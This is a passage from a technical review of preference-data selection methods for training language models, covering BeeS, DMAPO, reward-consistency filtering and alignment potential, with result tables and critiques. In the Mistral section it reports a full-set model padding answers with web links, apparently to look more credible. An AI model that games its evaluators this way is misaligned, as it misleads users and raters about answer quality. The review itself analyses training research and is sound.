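BeeS could be useful even if it doesn't beat the best single source, because a developer doesn't know in advance which source will be best. The implicit margin did better for both 8B models on the original UltraFeedback, while the external margin did better on Llama-UltraFeedback. The choice also mattered on the smaller tasks, where Skywork's margins failed on HH and the implicit margins failed on TL;DR.

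Averaging the length-controlled win rates over the four 8B settings gives an idea of what this protection is worth:

| Policy | Average |
|---|---|
| Train on the full set | 24.5% |
| Always use the external margin | 24.8% |
| Always use the implicit margin | 25.4% |
| Use whichever margin turns out better | 26.3% |
| Use BeeS, first version | 26.5% |
| Use BeeS, published version | 26.9% |

Always using one source barely improves on the full set. Switching from the implicit margin to the better margin in each setting adds 0.9 points, and switching from that to BeeS adds another 0.2 or 0.6. BeeS seems to help in these settings mostly by matching the better source without the user having to know which it is.

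A developer can get similar protection by testing. BeeS already requires scores from both sources, so trying each single margin on 6,000 pairs and keeping the better model would add less than two hours of training. A test on a few hundred prompts would easily detect a failure as large as the implicit margin's on TL;DR. It would often pick the worse source when the two perform similarly, but the chosen model would then be only slightly worse. BeeS is therefore most valuable to developers who cannot run such a test, or who would have to repeat it whenever their data changes.

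BeeS reached a higher peak only on TL;DR. Deng and colleagues attribute its 17-point lead there to the low priority it gives any pair that has a low margin from one source. The results for the implicit margin alone fit this explanation. Pairs with near-zero implicit margins gave a win rate of 43.00%, compared with 30.75% for the largest margins and 19.75% for the most negative. On this dataset, a high implicit margin was therefore not a reason to select a pair, but a strongly negative one was a reason to drop it. For most pairs, the product rule penalises a margin near −2 more than it rewards a high one, so it can make better use of such a source than ranking by that source alone.

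### Comparisons with other combination rules

The same explanation would be a reason to use the minimum rule, or a filter that drops pairs with a negative margin from either source and ranks the rest by the external margin. The published paper does not compare BeeS with the minimum or the mean, so its results cannot show that the product rule is the best way to combine the two margins.

The first version included an additive rule, DM-ADD, which is the closest it came to a test against the mean. On TL;DR, DM-ADD reached 63.75%, slightly below the external margin alone and almost 20 points below the product rule. Elsewhere the two rules performed similarly. The product rule led by 2 points on HH and trailed by 0.9 on UltraFeedback with the 3B model. In the four 8B settings, its length-controlled lead ranged from −1.5 to 0.9 points and averaged 0.1. The evidence for multiplying instead of adding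 therefore comes mainly from one run on TL;DR.

### Mistral and Qwen models

Deng and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback with responses sampled from that model. The low-gap row uses pairs selected by perplexity, where the two responses are about equally hard to predict.

| Training pairs | Length-controlled | Raw | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 |
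| 6,000 at random | 19.42% | 16.64% | 1,621 |
| 6,000 low-gap pairs | 13.31% | 14.35% | 2,525 |
| 6,000 chosen by DM-ADD | 23.67% | 18.21% | 1,527 |
| 6,000 chosen by BeeS | 26.04% | 20.53% | 1,568 |
| Full set | 18.00% | 18.77% | 4,189 |

The BeeS model's 8-point gain in length-controlled win rate over the full-set model is the largest for any model in these tables, but much of it comes from an unusual failure in the full-set model. That model filled its answers with web links, apparently to make them look more credible, and its answers became two and a half times as long as before. Its raw win rate was only 1.8 points below that of the BeeS model.

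Training on random pairs did not cause the problem, although they should contain the same proportion of link-filled responses as the full set. The model therefore seems to learn the habit only after many updates or from a high concentration of pairs that encourage it, as in the low-gap subset. BeeS beat random selection by 6.6 length-controlled points, which is a better estimate of the effect of selection itself.

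The Mistral comparison shows that the margins can carry over to another model family, since both scoring models were versions of Llama. It has no results for single margins, so it cannot show whether combining them helped. The abstract's range of 3% to 8% also covers Qwen models. The experiments stop at about 14 billion parameters because Deng and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models of 70 billion or more.

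### Other loss functions and a smaller β

A subset that BeeS selects might be useful only for DPO, so Deng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on it with three other losses:

- IPO pulls the implicit margin towards a fixed target, so the margin has no reason to grow without limit.
- KTO treats each response as good or bad by itself instead of comparing the two in a pair.
- SLiC stops pushing once the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one by a set amount.

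With the base model, training on the 6,000 BeeS pairs beat training on the full UltraFeedback set under all three losses, and by more than 12 points with IPO. With the instruct model, BeeS did better in most but not all comparisons. The baselines were random pairs and the full set, so these runs don't test whether selecting pairs by a single margin would have done as well. But they make it less likely that filtering helps only by correcting a problem specific to the DPO loss.

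The size of $\beta$ mattered as much as the filter. On Llama-UltraFeedback, the instruct model trained on the full set had a length-controlled win rate of 32.31% with $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.01$, what appears to be the same model reached 38.65%. This 6.3-point gain required no filtering and is larger than the 4 points that BeeS added at $\beta=0.1$. Filtering still helped at $\beta=0.01$, where BeeS reached 43.66%. If noise only shrank the learned margins evenly, lowering $\beta$ could have the same effect as filtering. The further 5 points suggest that the choice of pairs also matters in some other way, although $\beta=0.01$ may not have been the best value for the full set.

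Deng and colleagues say that BeeS also outperformed SimPO trained on the full dataset. SimPO scored 43.72%, while BeeS scored 45.17% after one pass over its pairs and 43.66% after two. The lead after one pass is within sampling error.

In some runs with $\beta=0.01$, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates dropped by more than 10 points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass through the data prevented this. Deng and colleagues still advise against small values of $\beta$, partly because the model may lose ability in other areas, such as reasoning.

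### Iterative DPO

Deng and colleagues also tested BeeS in three rounds of iterative DPO, where the model writes new responses in each round. Each round used 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to form a preference pair. One series of models trained on all 20,000 pairs, and the other trained on the 5,000 that BeeS ranked highest. Each pair of figures gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate, in percent.

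| Starting model and round | All 20,000 pairs | 5,000 chosen by BeeS |
|---|---|---|
| Base, round 1 | 17.64 / 13.36 | 16.35 / 13.09 |
| Base, round 2 | 23.06 / 22.45 | 23.79 / 24.17 |
| Base, round 3 | 29.03 / 30.86 | 32.31 / 33.91 |
| Instruct, round 1 | 40.51 / 43.90 | 42.20 / 45.74 |
| Instruct, round 2 | 42.51 / 49.23 | 46.40 / 50.60 |
| Instruct, round 3 | 44.51 / 53.12 | 48.49 / 54.99 |

The paper's introduction swaps the labels on the final result. The table has them the right way round, with 48.49% length-controlled and 54.99% raw.

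After three rounds, filtering had gained 3.3 length-controlled points for the base model and 4.0 for the instruct model. For the base model, filtering was slightly behind after round 1 and led only later. Small gains can build up because a better model writes better responses for the next round. A lucky first round can carry forward in the same way, and each series ran only once.

The experiment has no series trained on 5,000 random pairs. Each round used a single pass over the data, so the unfiltered models received four times as many updates as the filtered ones. Long training on the full set had already done worse than training on a random subset, both on TL;DR and, by the length-controlled measure, on Mistral. Some of the gain in iterative DPO could therefore come from training less in each round. Deng and colleagues conclude that the generated pairs are highly redundant, and a random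 series would test whether any 5,000 of them would have been enough.

They also say that filtering limits the growth in answer length that iterative DPO tends to cause, but the effect is small. The filtered models' answers still grew in every round, and by round 3 they were shorter than the unfiltered models' answers by 6% for the base model and 3% for the instruct model.

Filtering also saves little time here. Generating and scoring the responses took about 3.5 hours per round. Training on 20,000 pairs would take another 1.5 hours at the speed of the full UltraFeedback runs, so training on a quarter of them saves roughly an hour out of five, before counting the time to compute implicit margins.

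### Model judges and missing replications

A language model judged all of these comparisons. This is a particular risk for UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 produced the original labels and versions of GPT-4 also judged the trained models. A filter that keeps the pairs most typical of GPT-4's judgments would score well even where people disagree with those judgments. A blind human comparison of a few hundred answers from the BeeS, single-margin and full-set models would show whether the gains hold with human judges.

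No independent replication of the BeeS experiments seems to exist, although the datasets, models and code are public. Later papers have taken up parts of the work. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) borrows the setting of $\beta=0.01$ to test a different selection method. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) selects pairs by the degree of conflict between judgements on several aspects of quality, and it reports error margins with its scores.

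The closest thing to outside support comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025). In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, they combine two indicators of a pair's value so that their different errors offset each other, and report better alignment with less data across several model families. However, their indicators depend on the model being trained, and they find that a pair that helps one model can harm another. BeeS scores every pair once with a separate small model, so it would give both models the same subset.

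## How much data remains when every source must agree

A consensus filter keeps a pair only if every reward source supports its label. Each added source removes more of the wrong labels but also some correct ones, and the number of correct labels lost per wrong label removed rises with every source.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose that each judge picks the better response in 80% of pairs and that the judges' errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

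$$0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$$

of pairs. They are right in 94% of those. Three judges are unanimous on 52% of pairs and right in 98% of those. Fifteen judges are almost never unanimously wrong, but they agree on only about 3.5% of pairs.

For a preference pair to pass a filter, the judges must also agree with its label. The last two columns below assume that five in six labels are correct and that label errors are independent of the judges' errors.

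| Judges | All agree | Right when all agree | All support the label | Labels right in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 70% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 68% | 94.1% | 54% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 52% | 98.5% | 43% | 99.7% |
| 15 | 3.5% | nearly 100% | 2.9% | nearly 100% |

The first judge removes 1.25 right labels for every wrong one. The second removes 5 and the third removes 20. In a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, the third judge would discard about 6,500 right labels to catch about 330 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong label does at least 20 times as much harm as a right one does good. (Flipping the labels that every judge contradicts would save some of the data.)

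Real judges share errors. Suppose that on half of all pairs every judge gives the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and that on the other half they judge independently with the same accuracy. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, close to the 0.44 that Kohli measured among nine language-model judges. Three judges are unanimous on 76% of pairs, compared with 52% if they were fully independent, but they are right on only 86% of those. Fifteen judges are unanimous on 52% of pairs and right on 81% of those, because nearly all their agreement comes from the half where their verdicts are always the same. In this extreme case, going from three judges to fifteen discards a third of the remaining data and makes the labels less accurate.

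The most visible drawback of a strict filter is that it leaves fewer pairs. It may also leave few pairs for some kinds of prompt and remove the hard cases, where judges disagree because the answer depends on a subtle point or on a conflict between two aims. A random subset of the same size also has fewer pairs but largely avoids the other two problems, so it is the natural comparison for any filter.

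### A gate that accepts one response in 29

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a strict consensus filter called DMAPO. It sorts single responses, rather than pairs, into desirable, undesirable and discarded. The model then trains on the first two groups with KTO, a loss that treats each response as good or bad on its own.

Yao and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct, the model they wanted to train, to generate four responses to each of 13,559 training prompts from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Three copies of the language model Qwen3-8B then scored all 54,236 responses from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy, the process critic, checked for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported claims, and subtracted up to 0.15 from all three scores.

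A response counts as desirable if all three scores are at least 7, and as undesirable if all three are at most 4. In both cases, the variance of the scores must also be below 2.5. As with the minimum rule, a high score for conciseness cannot make up for a low one for factuality, and one low score is not enough to make a response undesirable. The filter accepted 951 desirable and 920 undesirable responses, 3.45% of the total.

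Disagreement explains only part of this loss. With a single evaluator, 12,847 responses pass, so about three-quarters fail because that evaluator gives them a middling score. A second evaluator reduces the number to 5,203 and a third to 2,043. The critic removes another 172.

The evaluators are the same model with different instructions, so they probably share many errors. Any two of them agree 91–94% of the time on whether a response scores at least 7. Frequent agreement is expected by chance because most responses score below 7 on every measure, but even after correcting for this, the average agreement is 0.61, where 1 is perfect. At least half of the responses received the same score for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. Three separate assessments should not match that often, so the scores may partly reflect one overall impression.

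### Results against the full pool and random subsets

The main test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o scores a model's answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10. IFEval uses fixed rules to check whether a model follows instructions, so its scores do not depend on a judge's preferences.

| Training data | Responses | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.41 | 52.7% |
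| All candidates | 54,236 | 7.05 | – |
| Random | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| Highest helpfulness scores | 1,871 | 7.18 | 53.2% |
| Score thresholds without the variance limit, random part | 1,871 | 7.20 | 53.3% |
| Full gate without the critic | 2,043 | 7.24 | – |
| Full gate with the critic (DMAPO) | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3% |

Cutting the pool to 1,871 random responses changed the MT-Bench score by only 0.05, so the amount of data hardly mattered here. Selecting the same number with the full gate raised the score by 0.40 over random selection. Each figure is an average of four training runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.11, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 0.40 gain. However, all the runs were scored on the same 80 questions, and the paper does not explain how the random responses that the gate would have discarded were labelled.

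Consensus among the three evaluators was not enough to improve the model. Without the critic, training lowered the model's score from 7.41 to 7.24. Nearly two-thirds of DMAPO's advantage over random selection came from having the critic remove the last 172 responses.

The acceptance rate shows a similarly abrupt change:

| Share accepted | Responses | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54,236 | 7.05 |
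| About 20% | 10,847 | 7.15 |
| About 10% | 5,424 | 7.20 |
| About 5% | 2,712 | 7.25 |
| 3.45% | 1,871 | 7.50 |
| About 1% | 542 | 7.18 |

Only the default setting beats the starting model. The decline near 1% suggests that a filter can be too strict, but the peak is so narrow that the experiment should be repeated independently before developers rely on where the peak falls. Lin and colleagues mostly got their best results on HH with 40–60% of the data.

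Some reported numbers are also hard to reconcile with the gate as described. Three scores that all fall between 7 and 10, or all between 1 and 4, can have a variance above 2.5 only if they lie near the ends of that range, as 7, 7 and 10 do. The variance limit should therefore rarely matter, yet dropping it raised the number of accepted responses from 1,871 to 4,297. The code may differ from the description, or such widely spread scores may be surprisingly common.

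### Other judges and other evaluators

Yao and colleagues also had two outside models compare DMAPO's answers with those of models trained by other methods. On 129 held-out prompts, GPT-4o chose DMAPO's answer over SimPO's in 50.4% of cases and SimPO's in 27.1%, a net lead of 23.3 points for DMAPO with a standard error of about 7.5. Claude Opus 4.7 gave DMAPO a net lead of 24.1 points. Because 129 is also the number of validation responses that passed the gate, these prompts may suit the filter. That concern does not apply to a second set of 200 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations, on which GPT-4o put DMAPO 24.0 points ahead.

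These comparisons are good evidence that the whole procedure beats SimPO trained on 10,000 pairs. They are weaker evidence that the filter helps, because DMAPO also trained on the model's own responses and used a different loss. The outside judges did not compare DMAPO with the random subset, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of filtering.

Changing the evaluator or its instructions changed which responses passed but had little effect on the trained model:

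| Evaluator | Share accepted | Overlap with default | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, default | 3.45% | 100% | 7.50 | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reworded instructions | 3.31% | 84.7% | 7.47 | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, stricter on factuality | 3.58% | 82.1% | 7.48 | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.82% | 71.4% | 7.45 | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.64% | 74.8% | 7.46 | 56.7% |

Rewording the instructions replaced about 15% of the selected responses. The stable scores suggest that many different subsets would work equally well, which is reassuring for anyone without access to the same evaluator. But they also make the critic's effect harder to explain, because replacing more than a quarter of the data changed the MT-Bench score by 0.05, while removing 172 responses, 8% of the data, changed it by 0.26.

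With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the gate accepted a similar share, 3.41%, but the model's MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80. The other training methods lowered it further, to between 7.55 and 7.75. Yao and colleagues conclude only that the gate behaves similarly on both models.

They also reject the claim that less data is always better. Their results support consensus filtering for general instructions, but the full pool had no human labels, and agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. Using less training data also doesn't necessarily reduce total computing time. DMAPO used 13.8 hours of A100 time, including 0.6 hours for training, while DPO on 10,000 existing pairs took 2.0 hours in total.

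### Agreement between different objectives

DMAPO's three scores all describe the quality of an answer. Agreement is harder to reach when the sources measure aims that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, proposed training on pairs that serve all the objectives at once. The published version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026), calls a pair reward-consistent if the chosen response has a strictly higher reward on every objective:

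$$r_j(x,y_w)>r_j(x,y_l)\quad\text{for every objective } j.$$

This is a consensus filter with one source per objective. In HelpSteer2, 60% of pairs fail the test for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for dropping those pairs. Training on a pair pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. If the rejected response is better on the second objective, adding that objective pushes the model the opposite way. Xu and colleagues prove that, for two existing methods that extend DPO to several objectives, these pushes do not conflict if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. The proof covers one pair at a time and assumes the rewards are correct, so it does not guarantee that the trained model improves on every objective.

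To test the filter, they took a Llama 3 8B model already trained for harmlessness and trained it further on pairs from UltraFeedback. The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The helpfulness column gives AlpacaEval win rates against the model before any preference training.

| Further training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
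|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Only reward-consistent pairs | 90.96% | 43.35% |
| Only inconsistent pairs | 43.12% | 74.12% |

Filtering protected harmlessness almost completely but lost about four-fifths of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may be responsible, but they did not test this by training on a random subset of the same size. The result for the inconsistent pairs, which the filter discards, suggests another cause, because training on them improved helpfulness slightly more than training on the full dataset did.

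### Generating more pairs instead of accepting fewer

Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS) replaces the lost pairs with new ones. For each prompt, a language model adds eight responses to the original two, which gives 45 possible pairs. Reward models score all ten responses on every objective, and RCS discards the inconsistent pairs. If the developer is adding one objective to a model already trained on others, RCS picks the remaining pair with the largest score gap on the new objective. If the developer is training on all objectives together, it picks the pair with the largest gap in average reward.

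Generating more responses per prompt leaves a smaller share of prompts without a consistent pair, so RCS can produce a dataset about as large as the original. In a test with 10,000 prompts on eight H800 GPUs, sampling took 15 minutes and training took 40.

In the same two-stage setting, RCS reached a harmless rate of 84.42% and a helpfulness win rate of 71.13%. It nearly matched the full dataset on helpfulness, but its harmless rate was about 6 points lower than the starting model's.

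This comparison mixes the effect of the filter with that of the new responses. Training on both objectives together gives a cleaner test, because the baseline RSDPO-W also samples new responses and picks the pair with the largest gap in average reward, but does not require consistency. RSDPO-W reached 94.03% on harmlessness and 70.06% on helpfulness, while RCS reached 96.34% and 77.01%. The 7-point gap in helpfulness is too large to attribute to the sample of test questions. This result is some of the most direct evidence that requiring agreement before averaging can beat averaging alone.

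RCS's headline average gain of 23.07 points is over the original dataset. Its average gain over RSDPO-W is 4.6 points, which is a better estimate of how much consistency adds.

In an experiment with HelpSteer2, requiring consistency raised harmlessness but lowered helpfulness. Choosing the pair with the largest helpfulness gap, consistent or not, gave 70.00% on harmlessness and 69.56% on helpfulness. Requiring consistency as well changed these to 84.15% and 62.85%. Choosing a consistent pair at random gave 86.73% and 55.04%, so among consistent pairs, choosing a large helpfulness gap still improved helpfulness. The harmlessness rate covers only harmful requests, so it would not reveal whether a model had begun to refuse innocent ones.

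### Fifteen objectives

Generating more responses stops yielding enough data when there are too many objectives. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to use reward-consistent pairs as a baseline for a training method with 15 objectives, including accuracy, creativity, candour and step-by-step explanation. They sampled 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts and had a large model, Qwen3-235B, grade every response from 1 to 5 on each objective. Their filter required the chosen response to score at least as high as the rejected one on every objective, which is looser than the published definition, where it must score strictly higher. After this filter and some further sampling constraints, fewer than 2,000 samples remained.

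With two unrelated objectives and no ties, one response would beat the other on both in half of all pairs, but with 15 such objectives, one would win on all of them in only one pair out of 16,384. At that rate, 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each, or 120 pairs per prompt, would yield about 150 usable pairs. Tong and colleagues found more, presumably because good answers tend to be good in several ways and because their filter allowed ties.

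Many of the 15 objectives also have little to do with a given prompt. Tong and colleagues note that a maths question is a poor test of ethical compliance. Even so, a small, meaningless difference between two maths answers' ethics scores can be enough to reject the pair. A filter that applied only the objectives relevant to each prompt would keep more data and lose little information.

Tong and colleagues dropped strict filtering for the baseline to keep its dataset as large as the others. Instead, they used answers from Qwen3-235B as the chosen responses and answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones, which restored all 20,000 pairs. After training on these pairs, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 38.58 over 16 benchmarks, compared with 32.78 before training and 44.81 for STAGE.

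The 38.58 figure is weak evidence about consensus filtering, because the dataset came from pairing a strong model with a weak one. Tong and colleagues did not report training on the strictly filtered samples. They considered fewer than 2,000 samples too few for a fair comparison, but DMAPO's best model was trained on 1,871. Whether 2,000 samples are enough depends on the model and training settings as well as the filter.

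### Three thousand pairs and the role of β

Deng and colleagues' main experiments used a fixed tenth of the data. To measure how performance changes with subset size, they also used BeeS to pick subsets of several sizes from Llama-UltraFeedback and trained the 8B instruct model on each with $\beta=0.01$. A subset of 3,000 pairs did about as well as the full set of 59,876.

The 3,000 pairs that BeeS selected are not necessarily the only ones that matter. With the same model and dataset at $\beta=0.1$, training on 6,000 random pairs came within a point of training on the full set, which suggests that much of the dataset is redundant for this model. Deng and colleagues did not report the same range of sizes for random subsets at $\beta=0.01$, so it is unclear how many pairs a developer could drop without any filter.

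They argue that a smaller $\beta$ makes each pair more useful, because the pair's weight in a DPO update, $\sigma(-\beta m_{\text{im}})$, then falls more slowly as the model learns the preference:

| Implicit margin | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 27% | 48% |
| 30 | 5% | 43% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 27% |
| 300 | practically 0% | 5% |

With $\beta=0.1$, a pair has little left to contribute once its margin reaches 30, so the model needs other pairs to keep changing. With $\beta=0.01$, the same pair keeps pushing until its margin reaches about 300. A small subset can then move the model as far as a much larger one would. (The gradient also contains $\beta$ as a constant factor, but common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel it.)

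The number of pairs needed therefore depends on $\beta$ as well as on the dataset. A developer who finds that 3,000 pairs suffice at $\beta=0.01$ may need more at $\beta=0.1$, and should choose the number of pairs and $\beta$ together.

A small $\beta$ also lets the model move too far from the reference model. The models that produced repeated or chaotic text were trained on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs selected by the external or the implicit margin alone. The Llama and Mistral models still answered most questions normally, but some answers contained stray symbols and code fragments, or ran words together. In one answer about how to dice vegetables, the spaces between words gradually disappeared.

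All the failures that Deng and colleagues describe involved filtered data. This fits the theory that wrong labels limit how far the margin can grow, since these subsets had few contradictory labels and $\beta$ restrained the margin only weakly. But they did not run the full UltraFeedback set with the same settings, so filtering may not have been the cause.

### Lost prompts and lost hard cases

The sweep over subset sizes measures only the harm from having fewer pairs, and the STAGE count shows only how few remain. DMAPO and Reward Consistency Sampling provide some evidence on the other two harms.

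Yao and colleagues checked whether the gate had narrowed the range of topics by grouping all the candidates into 200 clusters by meaning. The accepted responses covered 184 clusters, compared with 187 for a random subset of the same size, and were slightly more repetitive in wording. By cluster count, the gate barely narrowed the range, but a cluster counts as covered even if only one of its responses survives. Comparing how many responses each cluster lost would be more informative.

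The loss is much greater for a developer who needs pairs. Each pair requires a desirable and an undesirable response to the same prompt, and only 614 of the 13,559 training prompts had both, yielding 742 pairs. DPO on those pairs gave an MT-Bench score of 7.35, compared with 7.08 for 10,000 ordinary pairs, and SimPO also did better with the smaller set. ORPO, another preference-training method, did worse with the smaller set, scoring 7.32 compared with 7.42. Losing 95% of the prompts did not greatly lower scores on this general benchmark, though it could matter for a specialised subject with few prompts.

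Requiring every judge to agree removes a larger share of the hard pairs than of the data as a whole. Suppose that half the pairs are easy, with each judge right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each judge right 65% of the time. Average accuracy is still 80%. If three independent judges must agree, hard pairs make up 27% of what remains instead of 50%. If fifteen must agree, they make up about 0.3%. A check of which topics remain would miss this loss if every topic contained both easy and hard pairs.

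Filtering may have made DMAPO's model worse at maths. Its score on MT-Bench's maths questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70 after training, even though its overall score rose. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator penalises long derivations and that the gate leaves too few maths prompts. Models trained with DPO and SimPO on unfiltered pairs also got worse at maths, scoring 4.70 and 5.50, so filtering is not the only possible cause. A maths score for the model trained on the random subset would help show whether filtering contributed to the drop.

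Xu and colleagues tested the effect of losing difficult pairs more directly by adding back pairs in which the chosen response was worse on an objective by less than 1 point of reward. They trained the model in the same two stages as before.

| Inconsistent pairs added | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.42% | 71.13% |
| 5% | 83.07% | 71.67% |
| 10% | 82.11% | 73.04% |
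| 20% | 75.00% | 74.28% |

Adding 10% raised helpfulness by about 2 points and lowered harmlessness by about the same amount, though both changes are small enough that they could be partly chance. Adding 20% raised helpfulness by 3 points but lowered harmlessness by more than 9. Xu and colleagues propose using the prompt to decide which inconsistent pairs to keep, because the model may learn something from a conflict between objectives on a dangerous request that it would not learn from the same conflict on a routine question.

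## Experiments that favour small margins or model-specific selection

Deng and colleagues got good results from pairs with large margins, as did Lin and colleagues. Other researchers have done well with small margins, or by choosing different pairs for each model. They argue that a model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently, so training should concentrate on the others.

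### Keeping the lowest implicit margins

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) rank pairs by implicit margin and keep the lowest 10%. They compute the margins with a version of Llama 3 8B before and after preference training, then train other models on the selected pairs.

They give two reasons for preferring pairs with small margins. These pairs get more weight in a DPO update, so they change the model more. The scoring model is also least certain which response is better when the margin is zero, so the label should be most informative there.

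The two reasons agree only when margins are positive. As a margin falls further below zero, the update weight keeps rising towards 100%, but the uncertainty shrinks because the scoring model increasingly favours the rejected response. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin, so these pairs come first. If the scoring model contradicts at least a tenth of the labels, every selected pair has a negative margin. That is quite likely, since FsfairX contradicted 20–30% of the labels in most of the datasets that Djuhera and colleagues audited.

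The first reason also depends on the scoring model's margins predicting which pairs the model in training will be slow to learn. At the start of DPO, that model is identical to its reference model, so its own implicit margin is zero for every pair and every pair has the same weight, 50%.

The results are nevertheless good. The next table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Tulu 3, an 8B model trained with DPO, and RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2 2B. Each cell lists the percentages for the lowest 10%, a random 10% and the full set, in that order.

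| Dataset | Win rate after DPO | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 17.9 / 16.6 / 17.8 | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 |
| Skywork preferences | 20.6 / 19.6 / 18.1 | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 / 17.5 / 18.4 | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 / 18.6 / 18.7 | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 |
| HH (human labels) | – | 70.5 / 68.0 / 71.1 |

The selected pairs beat random ones in all nine comparisons. With DPO, the gain is only 0.9 to 1.3 points, about one standard error or less on 805 questions, but its consistency makes chance a less likely explanation. On average, random pairs score within 0.2 points of the full set, so most of the data in this set-up is redundant and selection can help only a little.

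Qi and colleagues say that their reward models beat those trained on the full set in over 67.5% of cases. But in their table, they do so on only 11 of 20 scores, and on only one of the four overall scores, the one for SHP. The results are stronger for DPO, where models trained on the selected pairs win 7 of 8 comparisons, counting raw and length-controlled win rates separately.

The overall scores average over a large trade-off. Training on the selected pairs instead of the full Skywork set raised accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions from 68.9% to 77.9%, but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. Most of the reasoning loss comes from having less data, since a random tenth of the pairs reached only 63.4%. The gain on hard chat questions seems to come from the selection, because the random tenth scored 64.3% on them.

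Length explains part of the benefit. The method tends to pick longer responses, and taking the longest tenth of the Skywork pairs gave 73.0% accuracy, about a quarter of the method's gain over random selection. Selecting less than 10% of the data was risky. On SHP, accuracy was between 69.8% and 71.1% for every share from 10% to 100%, but fell to 62.8% at 5%.

### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues combine a large external margin with a small implicit one. When training has fully succeeded, the policy's implicit margin should equal the true reward margin, so the difference between the two shows how much the policy has left to learn. With a reward model standing in for the true reward, and the implicit margin defined without $\beta$ as before, this difference is

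$$M_+=m_{\text{ex}}-\beta\,m_{\text{im}}.$$

This version gives its highest scores to pairs on which the reward model and the policy strongly disagree, even when the reward model is wrong. One example is the mislabelled pair described earlier, whose prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called when the accompanying passage does not say. The right response is "No answer", but the reward model scores a wrong one higher. The two margins, 6.2 and −5.5, differ by 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the filter would treat this pair as excellent training data.

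They therefore take the absolute value of each margin and call the result alignment potential:

$$M_{AP}=|m_{\text{ex}}|-\beta\,|m_{\text{im}}|.$$

The mislabelled pair now scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. A pair scores highly when the reward model's margin between the two responses is large and the policy's is small. To check the change, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from the top 10% under each formula and asked GPT-4 which response was better. GPT-4's choices matched the labels more often on the pairs with high alignment potential.

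Because the rule uses absolute values, the filter is likely to drop pairs that the policy ranks wrongly by a large margin and the reward model ranks correctly, even though training on them could correct a real mistake. The rule also doesn't protect against wrong labels when the policy's margin is near zero. Ignoring the sign of the external margin is safe only because the reward model also chose the labels in these datasets, so its margin is never negative. On a dataset with human labels, a pair could get a top score even though the reward model scores the rejected response much higher.

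The implicit margin is zero for every pair before DPO begins, so Huang and colleagues compute it from the starting model's average log-probability per token instead, as SimPO does. They also divide each margin by its standard deviation and multiply the implicit one by a weight, which they set to 2.5 in two of their three filtering datasets. If the two margins are uncorrelated, the implicit part accounts for 86% of the variation in the score. Alignment potential in these runs therefore mostly selects pairs whose two responses have similar average log-probabilities under the starting model.

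In the main filtering test, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B were trained with SimPO on the top 40% of each dataset, about 24,000 pairs. Compared with a random 40%, selecting by alignment potential raised their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.5 and 6.2 points, respectively. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended instructions, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by either margin alone did worse. The methods ranked in the same order with a different reward model and with DPO in place of SimPO.

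In another experiment, 30,000 selected pairs beat the full UltraFeedback-based set of about 60,000 by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. The selected pairs came from a pool that included new prompts written by the language model, so the gain is not due to filtering alone.

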